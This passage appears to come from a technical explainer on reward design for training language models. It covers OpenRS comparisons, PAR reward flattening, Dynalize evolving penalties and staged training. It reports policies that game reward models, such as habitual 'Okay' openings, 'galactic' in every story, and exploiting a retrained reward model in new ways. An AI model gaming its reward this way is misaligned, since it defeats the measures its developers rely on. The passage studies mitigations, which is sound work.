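Some requirements of open-ended work, such as a word limit or a required format, are easy to check. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a system that checks these separately and uses comparisons for the rest. OpenRS picks one output at random from each group as a reference and compares the others with it. For eight outputs, this takes seven comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. Both numbers double if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

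The judge first lists how the two outputs differ, then writes weighted criteria that fit those differences. On each criterion it gives the output between −2 (much worse than the reference) and +2 (much better). A program then takes the weighted average. If an essay gets +1 on accuracy, with a weight of 3, and −2 on style, with a weight of 1, its score is $(3-2)/4 = 0.25$. The full reward is

$$R = s + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c,$$

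where $s$ is this average and $\phi_c$ is +1 if the output meets requirement $c$ and −1 if it doesn't.

Unlike HERO's gate, these checks don't guarantee that a failing output ranks below a passing one. Failing one check lowers the reward by $2\gamma$, while the comparison terms of two outputs can differ by up to 4. A well-written essay that breaks the word limit can therefore still get the highest reward unless $\gamma$ is above 2. The paper mentions that developers can also use a check as a hard gate, but its training reward adds the check terms to the comparison term.

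Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data with three rewards. On five benchmarks, the model averaged 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when the OpenRS judge scored outputs one at a time, and 71.3 when the judge compared outputs with each other. Nearly three quarters of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by one point.

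Other ablations measured how often the judge agreed with the preference labels in two collections of paired responses.

| Version of the judge | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Scores one response at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Writes criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Sees both responses but doesn't list the differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |

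Writing the criteria before seeing the responses hurt results about as much as removing comparisons entirely. A fixed rubric may therefore lose much of what makes comparisons useful. No ablation removed the pass/fail checks, so the experiments don't show whether combining them with comparisons helped.

OpenRS counted a pair as a tie if the judge's preference changed with the reading order. Ties rose from about 30% of pairs at the start of training to 45% by step 70. With the same judge model, the rate on the benchmarks was 6% to 20%. Training probably produced more ties because outputs from one policy resemble each other. Jia and colleagues drop a prompt when too many of its pairs tie, so that training doesn't amplify differences the judge can't reliably detect. Judging took 45% of the time for each training step and used 128 GPUs.

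Unlike win rates and tournament rewards, the checks can show when every output in a group breaks a rule. They miss faults that a program can't detect, such as a misrepresented source.

### Flattening the reward above a reference

A developer can also keep the graded reward but make extra points worth less as the score rises. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a response from the starting model:

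$$r' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

This method is called Preference as Reward (PAR) because its result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. If the reference scores 5, then scores of 5, 7, 9 and 30 become 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. The scoring error from the first section, which raised a draft from 9 to 30, would add only 0.02. Multiplying $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ by a large enough constant would make the curve so steep that it became a gate with its pass mark at the reference score.

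Most of the evidence for PAR comes from experiments with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on general requests and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with those of the starting model. After one pass through the data, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1% when trained with raw scores and 70.8% when trained with PAR.

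Limiting the reward did not by itself keep the win rate high. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%, perhaps because the limits rise along with the scores. Rescaling scores using the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, but the win rate fell during a second pass through the data. PAR's win rate stayed high, and its reference point doesn't move as the policy improves.

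PAR helped less under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% on raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, 84% to 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly stabilises the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably another reason. PAR can shrink an exploit's lead to 0.02, but if the other responses score alike, the division enlarges that lead again.

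Flattening also can't separate an exploit from a good response when both score moderately high. The reward model's estimated preferences became unreliable above about 0.8, which a response reaches when it scores only 1.4 points above the reference. According to the paper, PAR did little to raise peak quality. Its main benefit was to keep quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

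### Penalising faults as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model's score as it is and subtract a penalty for each known fault. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$r(y) = r_{\text{RM}}(y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if output $y$ shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Every five training steps, a strong language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model checks every output against the current list, and a penalty is removed once none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

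A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters was trained for 200 steps on two open-ended tasks, counselling replies and short stories. The counselling benchmark was MindEval, and the writing benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

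The penalties raised the best score and slowed the later decline. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and graded the counselling results in this table, so it might have favoured outputs without the faults it had named. But with Kimi K3 as the grader, the final score was also higher with penalties (4.06) than without them (3.54).

Many of the faults were harmless in a single output. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A gate that checks one story at a time would have no reason to reject it for that word. The model that proposes penalties can detect these habits because it reads many outputs together.

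Retraining the reward model on these faults did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues expanded the original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 that favoured responses without the faults. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6% and 78.5%), and the policy exploited it too, mostly in new ways.

A penalty of 0.5 removes the incentive for a habit only if the habit raises the reward model's score by less than 0.5. Some common faults persisted at low rates until the end. The method also reacts only after a fault has appeared in several outputs, and the model that proposes penalties has to recognise it. An invented source is harder to spot than an overused opening because it looks real until someone checks it. Unlike Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO, Dynalize has no comparison with a design that uses win rates, so it is unclear whether the penalties would still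 help in such a design. Baldo and colleagues did leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences in score still had only a small effect.

### Using the two in sequence

Developers can also use a gate in one stage of training and a graded reward in the next. Tao and colleagues used a gate this way before applying HERO. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen3-4B-Base, it mixed languages and produced irrelevant text. They therefore had the base model answer problems, kept 2,000 answers that were correct, entirely in English and properly ended, and trained the model to imitate them. This raised its average score on the easily checked benchmarks from 43.3% to 48.2%, and GRPO with HERO's reward then raised it to 62.0%.

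A gate suits the first stage because it can check for basic faults that a reward model might miss, and because the samples at that stage come from the starting policy, so the quantilizer bound applies. A graded reward can then distinguish between acceptable outputs in the later stage, though the bound no longer holds there.

Fu and colleagues used a similar order, but they first trained the model to imitate the preferred response from each pair in an existing dataset instead of its own filtered outputs. They then used PPO with a reward model. For the later stage, Baldo and colleagues cite recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Kimi as examples of training in which language models grade open-ended outputs against rubrics.

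These recipes show that developers use the designs, but they don't show that filtering before reinforcement learning is the best order. Tao and colleagues started from the same filtered model for every reward they compared, and they did not test filtering after reinforcement learning or alternating between the two.
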